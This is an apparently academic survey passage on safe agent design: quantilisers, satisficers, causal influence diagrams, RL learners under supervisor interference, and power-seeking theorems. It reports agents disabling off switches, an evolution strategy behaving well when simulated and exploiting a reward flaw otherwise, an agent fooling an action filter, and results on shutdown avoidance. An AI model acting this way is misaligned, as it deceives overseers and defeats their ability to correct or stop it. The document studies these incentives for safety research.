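With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted source. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, the trusted source is equally likely to take any of them, and one is disastrous. The source takes the disastrous action one time in 1,000. If the objective ranks it among the top 100, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ takes it one time in 100, which is the most the bound allows. If it ranks lower, the quantiliser never takes it. A maximiser always takes it if it ranks first.

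The quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions, so an extremely high score does no more damage than a slightly high one. Suppose the ordinary actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the disastrous one mistakenly scores 10. The quantiliser still takes it 1% of the time. Now consider an agent trained with the KL penalty used in RLHF, with a penalty weight of 1. If training fully optimised the objective, the agent would multiply each base probability by $e^{g(a)}$ and rescale. It would take the disastrous action 93% of the time, compared with 0.16% if that action scored 1.

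### What the designer has to choose

For a given $q$ and base distribution $\pi_0$, the best objective $g$ for a quantiliser is the designer's utility $U$. A quantiliser never gives an action a probability above $\pi_0(a)/q$, whatever $g$ is. The best policy for the designer within that limit puts as much probability as possible on the actions with the highest expected $U$, and a quantiliser does this when $g = U$. But a designer who could write down $U$ would also want $q$ to be as small as possible. The difficult decisions are therefore how to set $q$ and which base distribution to trust.

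In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 1, the disastrous action ranks first, and its true value is $c$ lower than its score. The other scores are correct. The designer's expected utility is then approximately

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{c}{1000\,q}.$$

| | $c = 5$ | $c = 50$ | $c = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation ($q = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| $q = 0.5$ | 0.74 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
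| $q = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.45 | −4.05 |
| $q = 0.01$ | 0.50 | −4.00 | −49.00 |
| Maximiser | −4.00 | −49.00 | −499.00 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best $q$ of $\sqrt{0.002\,c}$, which is 0.1 when $c$ is 5 and 1 when $c$ is 500. A designer who fears a worse disaster should therefore stay closer to the base distribution. The designer usually lacks the information this calculation uses, since anyone who knew which action was disastrous would forbid it.

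The limit on probabilities protects the designer against rare mistakes but not common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small model with five possible outputs, in which one flawed score overrates two rare outputs. As an agent picks the best-scoring output from more samples, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. A quantiliser with $q = 0.2$ would average a true reward of 0.79 in the same model, because it excludes the two most common outputs, which are mediocre or worthless, and the overrated outputs stay fairly rare.

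A second flawed score in the same model overrates the most common output, which has a true reward of 0 and makes up half of the base distribution. A quantiliser with any $q$ up to 0.5 would always produce this output. The bound on harm still holds, but it offers little protection because the base distribution is already so harmful.

Choosing the best of $N$ samples (best-of-$N$ sampling) gives a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, and the chance of this is at most $N$ times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$.

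### When the guarantee fails

The bound on harm assumes that the objective never underrates an action. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions has a hidden loss of 1,000 and another has a hidden gain of 1,000. The trusted source breaks even on average, so its record looks harmless. If the top 100 actions include the hidden loss but not the hidden gain, the quantiliser loses an average of 10 per decision.

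Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared the guarantees of imitating, quantilising and maximising. He divides the designer's utility into the part the objective states and a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations. If hidden gains are limited but hidden losses are not, quantilising has the best guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither is limited, only imitating has any guarantee. A designer who is confident that the objective never overrates an action by much therefore has a good reason to maximise it.

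Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Two draws with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and ten draws can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. If the harms from separate decisions add up, the total is still at most ten times the base harm. But some harms depend on a combination of actions, as when a trading program's buy and sell orders each look ordinary but together spell out the code of a harmful program. Quantilising over whole plans restores the original bound, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

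Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the objective measured how far it leaned. The quantilisers learned by imitating only the demonstrations that scored highest on the objective. On all three tasks, they did better by the designer's measure than agents trained to maximise the objective. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the pinball task's 380 recorded games was only about four games.

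*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues against relying on a language model as the base distribution, although such a model has learned from a great deal of human behaviour. The designer may lose the formal guarantee relative to normal human actions, and the model may reproduce the actions of deceptive agents. Quantilising also adds little selection for the compute it uses. Keeping the top tenth requires about ten samples for each one kept, which, according to the post, is probably uncompetitive with training a larger model for longer. With a uniform base distribution, no human judgement restrains the agent, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes such quantilisers in its analysis of power-seeking.

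A designer could instead make a maximiser cautious through its objective. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AI systems for their work, so that a misaligned one would have something to lose by rebelling. A system that valued every additional unit of resources equally might require an enormous payment. The paper therefore proposes building systems that value each additional unit less than the one before, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. In a reply to a reader, one of its authors said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

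### Satisficers and exact targets

Simon's satisficer stops at any action that reaches its threshold, so the result can depend heavily on how it searches. If it draws from a base distribution until an action passes, it behaves like a quantiliser whose $q$ is the share of base actions that pass. In the example with 1,000 actions, about 100 pass a threshold of 0.9, so the agent has about a 1% chance of taking the disastrous action. With a threshold of 0.999, two actions pass and the chance is 50%. A satisficer that searches in some other way might find the disastrous action first.

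The designer therefore has to choose a threshold high enough to be useful but low enough for many ordinary actions to meet. The agent also needs a rule for what to do if no action can reach the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models choice when a target has not been reached.

A satisficer might build a maximiser, because building one is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantiliser is less likely to do this if the trusted source that supplies its base distribution would rarely do it. If that source would hand a decision to a maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would do so at most one time in 100,000.

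*Aspiration-based* agents avoid this problem differently, by making the expected total of some quantity exactly equal to a target. A maximiser given the task would overshoot that target. Suppose an agent at home should bring back three apples on average. The market sells them in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. Walking always works, but the bus arrives in time only two times in three.

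| Plan | Apples | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk and buy two packs, with equal probability | 0 or 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Take the bus, then buy one or two packs with equal probability | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Walk and buy one pack | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three plans meet the target, but the first shows that meeting a target doesn't alone make an agent moderate. An agent told to restore the climate to its pre-industrial temperature could similarly randomise between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming.

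Aspiration-based agents therefore work step by step. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect after each action. For the bus these are 2 and 4, so a target of 3 lies halfway between them. At each new state, the agent sets its next target at the same fraction of the range available there. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so the new target is 4.5. If the bus is late, the agent gets nothing, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4.5 = 3$, which matches the original target. The same reasoning works for any number of steps because expectations are linear. When no single action fits the target, the agent chooses randomly between one whose target is too low and one whose target is too high, with probabilities set so that the average is right. It can meet any target between the lowest and highest possible expected totals if its model of the world is correct.

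If the agent's target is an amount of the designer's utility, the best target is the highest possible total, which the agent can reach only by maximising. A lower target makes sense when the designer wants a particular amount or doesn't trust the measure at extreme values. Many plans can meet a lower target, so the designer can add a criterion for choosing between them, such as low variance or little change to the surroundings. But if the agent optimises that criterion as far as it can, errors in the criterion can cause the same problems as errors in the original objective.

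### Agents as functions from payoffs to choices

*Higher-order game theory* describes all of these agents as functions. An agent is any function $\psi$ that takes a payoff function $u$ and returns the set of options the agent might choose, where $u$ assigns a payoff to each option. A maximiser returns the options with the highest payoff, and a satisficer returns those at least as good as some reference option. A rock returns the same option whatever the payoffs are. This definition separates the payoff function an agent is given from how the agent responds to it, as $A(g)$ does in the designer's two-level problem.

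Some utility function fits any single decision, so critics object that maximisers can mimic most of these agents' behaviour. It is harder to find one utility function that fits an agent's decisions when the options change. Suppose a teacher picks any student with an above-average score. If Alice has 5 and Bob has 4, only Alice qualifies. If Charlie joins with a score of 0, the average falls to 3 and Bob qualifies too. A maximiser with a fixed utility for each student can't match both choices, because it would have to prefer Alice to Bob in the first case and be indifferent between them in the second. A utility function that also depends on who else is in the class can fit both, but it only restates the teacher's rule.

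Mimicking a quantiliser in this way also loses its protection. If we give the top 100 actions a utility of 1 and the others 0, a maximiser is indifferent among the 100 and has no reason to choose between them at random. If one of them is disastrous, the maximiser might take that action every time. The quantiliser takes it only 1% of the time because its decision rule requires a random draw, which the designer has to build into the agent separately from the objective.

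## Incentive diagrams and learners whose actions are altered

An objective can give an agent incentives that its designer did not intend, such as to infer people's race or change their opinions. *Causal influence diagrams* help designers find these incentives before building the agent, using only a sketch of which variables affect which. The standard analysis assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, but learners' policies often aren't, and two learners with the same reward can have different incentives because they update their estimates differently.

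### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. *Decision nodes* stand for what the agent chooses, *utility nodes* for what its objective counts, and *chance nodes* for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision node, the arrow means that the agent observes the first before it chooses.

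*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four notions for diagrams with a single decision, each with a test that uses only the arrows.

| Notion | What it means for a variable X | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed X before choosing | X would be a requisite observation if the designer added an arrow from X to the decision |
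| Response incentive | Every optimal policy would sometimes choose differently if someone changed X | After removal of the arrows from non-requisite observations, a directed path leads from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also set X | After the same removal, a directed path leads from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's choice matters to its utility through its effect on X | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

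An observation is *requisite* if it can still provide information about the agent's utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. To check this, the designer looks for an unblocked path between the observation and any utility node that the decision affects, following arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path unless it is a common effect of its two neighbours on that path. A common effect blocks the path only when the agent knows neither it nor any of its consequences.

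Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on arrows alone can do better than these. If a variable fails a test, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can create the incentive, and if it passes, some choice will. The tests therefore show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are.

### Predicting grades and recommending posts

In one of the paper's examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this imagined population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The objective is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the actual one.

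High school is a requisite observation because an open path runs from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Gender is not requisite because its only arrow leads to the prediction, and the only path onwards from there runs through high school. The prediction and high school are both already given. Removing the arrow from gender to the prediction still leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction. The model therefore has a response incentive on race but not on gender, and every optimal policy may treat an applicant differently because of race, even though the model never observes it.

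The university can remove this incentive by hiding the high school from the model. But race then has value of information, because it is now a clue to the student's education. If the model later gained access to race, or to something correlated with it, the model could perform better by using that information.

A recommender system illustrates the difference between the two notions of control. It chooses posts to maximise clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and posts and opinions together determine the clicks. All the chance nodes have value of control, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected to treating such cases as incentives. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, they argued, but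 we can infer little from that about how it will play. An instrumental control incentive also requires a path from the decision to the node, so only the later opinions and the clicks have one.

Formally, let $X_d$ be the value that X would take if the agent chose $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if X took that value while everything else stayed as it was under the agent's policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X after an observation $o$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative choice $d$ gives

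$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

Suppose that a calm post keeps the user calm and an inflammatory post makes the user angry, with these chances of a click:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 50% | 30% |
| Inflammatory post | 40% | 80% |

The optimal policy shows the inflammatory post and gets a click 80% of the time. If the user saw the same post but had the opinions that a calm post would have produced, the click rate would be 40%. The two rates differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

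Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The inflammatory post then scores 40% and the calm one 50%, so the optimal policy shows the calm post. The diagram no longer has a path from posts through later opinions to the objective. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on without the influence of earlier posts.

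### Where the analysis assumes an optimal policy

All four definitions refer either to the highest utility any policy can achieve or to what every optimal policy does. In the earlier paper *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledged that "a perfect rationality assumption is implicit throughout our work" and that this assumption is almost always unrealistic. They defended it by arguing that rational behaviour is a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent, so such behaviour gives a clue to what an agent is striving for. Carey and colleagues said, less strictly, that the agent need only be smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

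The assumption matters more for some tests than for others. If no path leads from the decision through X to utility, the agent's choice cannot affect its utility through X, and the proof of this holds for any policy. The response test relies more on the assumption, because a result of no incentive guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores the variable. For example, a grade predictor trained on few students might still use gender because of a chance correlation in its data.

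An agent may also fail to act on an incentive that the diagram shows. A recommender that starts with calm posts and never tries another kind will not discover that angry users click more. More experience would correct this, so it fits the 2019 paper's defence. That defence is weaker if a learner with unlimited experience can still settle on a policy that is suboptimal in its environment.

### When someone changes the agent's action

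Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study learners of this kind. They start with an ordinary *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. They then add a rule for how the agent's policy becomes an action:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s).$$

If nothing interferes, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a *modified-action Markov decision process*, this probability can be any function of the state and the whole policy. The function can represent the effect of a supervisor who blocks dangerous moves, a damaged motor, or an overseer who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

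An agent could avoid such alterations in two ways. It could move to states where they constrain it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent could also shape its policy so that the alteration does not occur, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. They call this tendency an *adversarial policy incentive*. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent did learn to fool a trained filter that screened its actions.

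Langlois and Everitt compare four learning algorithms. Three of them keep a table of action values, as the Q-learner in the hungry-thirsty grid did. After an action takes place and leads to state $s'$, they move that action's entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of a next action in $s'$. The three differ only in which next action they use.

- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimate in $s'$.
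- *Virtual Sarsa* draws an action from the agent's own policy in $s'$, whether or not that action will take place.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that does take place in $s'$, after any alteration.

The fourth algorithm, an *evolution strategy*, keeps no such table. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most.

Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody altered the agent's actions. When a supervisor replaces one action with another, Q-learning uses the result to update its value estimate for the replacement, not for the action the agent chose. It also calculates the update as if the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy if it gradually stops exploring. Neither algorithm has either of the two adversarial incentives.

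Empirical Sarsa includes future alterations in its estimates because it learns from the actions that are actually taken. But it still picks its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out. If it converges, its policy can therefore steer away from states with supervision, but it has no incentive to disguise itself from a supervisor who is already there. The evolution strategy compares policies only by how much reward they earn. If it finds the best policy, that policy is optimal for the environment with the alterations and can have both incentives.

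The convergence proofs cover values stored in a table, not in a neural network. They also require every action to take place in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration doesn't guarantee this, since a supervisor might block some action every time the agent tries it.

### A supervisor who simulates the agent

In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

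Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm learned the same policy in every run. The averages in the table follow from the task's rules once exploration has stopped.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
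| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning values the choice of reality at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$ and the choice of simulation at 1.2, so it keeps choosing reality even though the supervisor repeatedly stops it. During training, exploration occasionally lets an exploit go through in reality, and the entry for exploiting is updated only on those occasions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the abort, so it values reality at $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$ and simulation at 0.6.

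The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation so that it could exploit the flaw in reality. An agent that completed the task properly everywhere would average a reward of only 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. That benefit depends on someone then correcting the reward, and until then these agents never complete the task.

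### Off switches and whisky

Ignoring alterations is not always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also used two small grids adapted from work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but each later action has a 90% chance of being random.

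| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, and none of the algorithms achieves it. Those that leave the off switch alone do so because they ignore alterations, which also keeps them from learning that whisky is harmful. (Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated on the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.)

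Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference came from whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores alterations. The difference depends instead on which next action the algorithm uses in its update.

The designer can make the agent avoid whisky and also leave its off switch alone by choosing which actions its experience records. If the experience records the action the agent chose after drinking whisky, and not the random one that took place, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. If interruptions by the supervisor are still recorded as altered actions, the same agent leaves its off switch alone. The method works only when the alteration depends on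 the agent's action probabilities in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor who simulates the agent, because that supervisor's response depends on what the policy does in other states.

A further experiment had only one step. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the more probable the policy made an action, the less likely that action was to take place. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy chose the action with reward −1 65% of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, averaged −0.54, which is worse than the 0 it would get by choosing all three actions equally often. It behaved unlike any of the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

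### No policy that fits its own values

Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. Suppose an agent can gain 2, lose 2, or gain 1 and choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. A supervisor replaces the third action with the second only when the policy picks the third with certainty.

As long as the policy does not always choose the third action, that action is worth more than 2, so the agent should always choose it. But once it always does, the supervisor intervenes at the next step, and the third action is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, which is worse than taking 2. No policy is therefore optimal according to the values computed under it.

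### Environments that react to the policy

Other people besides supervisors also respond to what an agent tends to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving may look best. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers start cutting in front of them. Careful driving then takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit.

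In the environments that Bell and colleagues study, the next state and the reward can depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. This is a larger change than altering the agent's actions, because the value of an action can now change as the agent's policy changes. Q-learning could learn an action's value in the previous setting because the action had the same consequences whenever it took place.

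The name comes from *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's probability $p$ of taking only the closed box and puts 10 in that box with probability $p$. The other box always contains 5.

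| Probability of taking one box | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. A learner that compares actions therefore shifts towards taking both. As it does so, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and the learner ends up with 5. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10.

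Bell and colleagues prove that this reflects a general limit on learners that act on estimated action values. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if it only takes actions with the highest $q_\pi$. If a learner comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimated values, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, then it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, it would eventually estimate that another action was better and switch.

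Q-learning and Sarsa meet the condition on estimates if they store values in a table, keep exploring and use suitable learning rates, and if the environment responds smoothly to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Always taking one box meets this condition, so an agent that stopped exploring early could settle on taking one box, which is the best policy.

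A ratifiable policy can also be the best policy. Suppose an agent has to choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, goes to the city the agent is more likely to visit. If both cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and this is also the best policy. But an agent that usually takes its highest-valued action and explores less and less can't settle on an even split, so it never converges. Softmax agents did converge in an asymmetric version of this problem when the randomness of their choices fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which such agents almost surely never converge. They leave policy-gradient methods to future work.

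The designer can correct the Newcomb learner by subtracting 6 from its objective when it takes both boxes. Taking both boxes is then worth 1 less than taking one box at every $p$, so the learner settles on one box and the designer gets 10. An agent that compares whole policies would take one box with or without this penalty.

An influence diagram could represent Newcomb's problem by making the agent's whole policy the decision. A path would then run from the policy through the prediction to the payoff, giving an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. An optimal policy would use this path, but a learner that compares only actions does not. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues mentions the related limitation that using influence diagrams effectively assumes agents reason about the causal effects of their decisions, which some agents may not do.

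### Relaxing the assumption

One response is to draw the diagram of the problem the algorithm solves, even if that problem differs from the environment. Langlois and Everitt do this for Q-learning. Their diagram leaves out the alterations, and the usual tests apply because Q-learning's final policy is optimal for that simpler problem. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyse a training method that rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner choosing an action has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, but with this method it has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. Using such diagrams still requires an optimal policy for some problem, and empirical Sarsa shows that a learner's objective may not correspond to any well-defined problem.

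Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, instead make the decision rule part of the model. They add a node for each agent's rule and a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules the agent might adopt given the rest of the game. The relation can require a best response, but it can also describe an agent that accepts anything close to the best, acts at random or minimises its utility. However, they prove their graphical tests complete only for agents that give best responses, so a designer with another kind of learner has to work out what that learner responds to.

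Experiments can help identify which part of a system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse chooses between left and right on icy ground, where it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns of this, it should choose left instead. A trained policy with fixed parameters usually cannot adapt in this way, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as the agent, not the policy it produces.

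The same kind of experiment would distinguish Langlois and Everitt's learners. If a designer changed the supervisor's rule and retrained the learners, the evolution strategy's policy could change, but Q-learning's would not. The designer wouldn't need to assume that either learner was optimal, although the proof that Kenton and colleagues' procedure recovers a correct diagram assumes that every agent gives a best response in every situation.

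Recent work still often starts from optimal policies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an optimal policy in an influence diagram as one that maximises expected utility. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the 2021 analysis as an account of the incentives a system already has, and proposes adding an incentive to a running agent and measuring how much its behaviour changes. By this measure, an incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem, however the designer describes it.

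## Retargetable decision rules and power-seeking

An influence diagram helps a designer find what an agent with a given objective might try to control. A designer who is unsure which objective the agent will end up pursuing also needs to know what most objectives would lead to. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, without assuming that the agent maximises. They find that if changing an agent's objective can easily redirect its behaviour, most objectives lead it to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

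Results on retargetable decision rules build on a theorem about perfect maximisers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as roughly the most reward it could earn from there onwards, averaged over many reward functions. Its theorem about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and can settle in any of several states, one of which is shutdown. Any reward function can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. Among all the rearrangements, at least as many make it optimal to settle somewhere else as make it optimal to shut down, because an agent that stays on can choose among several states to settle in.

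### Orbits and the counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli replace the reward function with a parameter $\theta$, which can be any setting that affects what the agent does. They also replace the optimal policy with an arbitrary decision rule. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in set $A$, and define $f(B \mid \theta)$ likewise for set $B$. For example, $A$ might contain only shutdown, and $B$ might contain every outcome the agent can reach only by staying on.

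The *orbit* of $\theta$ is the set of all versions of it that have the same entries in some order. If $\theta$ assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes, its orbit has six members. A decision rule is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(A \mid \phi\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\theta).$$

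A rule is *n-retargetable* if $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ all do this, produce only parameters that the designer's model allows, and never produce the same parameter as one another, even from different starting parameters.

The main theorem then follows by counting. Let $O_A$ be the members of an orbit that favour $A$, and $O_B$ those that favour $B$.

1. Apply $\phi_1$ to every member of $O_A$. Each result favours $B$, so it belongs to $O_B$.
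2. A permutation can be undone, so different members give different results. There are therefore as many results as there are members of $O_A$.
3. Do the same with $\phi_2$ and the rest. No two permutations produce the same result, so the $n$ groups of results do not overlap.
4. $O_B$ therefore contains $n$ separate groups, each as large as $O_A$, which gives $|O_B| \ge n\,|O_A|$.

So among the parameters that strictly favour one set over the other, at least $n/(n+1)$ favour $B$. The proof doesn't require the agent to maximise anything.

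### Three outcomes in six orders

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Set $A$ contains the ghost and set $B$ contains the two fruits. The three outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and the ghost has each utility in two of them.

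The table gives the chance that the player chooses a fruit under six decision rules. The Boltzmann chooser is a softmax agent with a temperature of 1, and the satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Orders favouring fruit, ghost, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4, 2, 0 |
| Minimiser | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4, 2, 0 |
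| Boltzmann chooser | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 4, 2, 0 |
| Satisficer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2, 0, 4 |
| Random choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 6, 0, 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0, 6, 0 |

The maximiser chooses the ghost only when it has the highest utility, and the minimiser only when it has the lowest. Each case occurs in two orders. The satisficer favours fruit in only two orders. In the other four, the ghost is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer favours neither the ghost nor fruit. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because no order makes it favour the ghost.

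The maximiser, minimiser, Boltzmann chooser and satisficer each choose fruit exactly two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six orders. Their choices depend only on utilities, and each outcome has each utility equally often, so on average each agent chooses equally often among the three outcomes, two of which are fruit.

The last two rules do not depend on the utilities. Random choice is always more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost, because there are two fruits and one ghost. It counts as retargetable because no ordering of the utilities makes it favour the ghost, so there is no case in which it would need to be redirected towards fruit. The rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities cannot make it pick a fruit. A rule that ignores its parameter can therefore favour the larger set, unless it is built to favour the smaller one.

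Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This version requires $B$ to contain $n$ *copies* of $A$, meaning that each of $n$ different relabellings of the outcomes turns the options in $A$ into options in $B$. With 1,000 fruits and one ghost, at least 1,000 of every 1,001 orders that favour either side would favour fruit.

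Having more options in $B$ is not enough. Suppose the player can choose either the ghost for certain or one of two gambles on the fruits. One gamble gives a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the cherry, and the other reverses these chances. If utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes in some order, a maximiser prefers the ghost in four of the six orders, because even a sure 9 is better than a 70% chance of 10. The set of gambles is larger, but it contains no copy of a sure outcome.

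### Leaving the first room

A trained agent can choose only among outcomes it has learned to reach. To cover such agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision rule, with a reward function as its input and a policy as its output. They consider a simple learner that tries five actions and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. They prove that, for a given action, at least four times as many ways of assigning the rewards to the actions lead the learner to favour the other four over that action as lead it to favour that action over the other four.

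Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. Many more outcomes are possible outside the first room than inside it, so they ask whether training produces an agent that leaves. The agent's reward depends on the items it holds at the end, and each type of item has a fixed value.

The answer depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so it resembles the player who always picks the ghost. Suppose another algorithm can also explore three more rooms. Its agent can finish with a key if it stays in the first room, and with a sword or both items if it leaves. Suppose also that the items all have different positive values. If the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, because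 otherwise it would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game, to be even easier to redirect.

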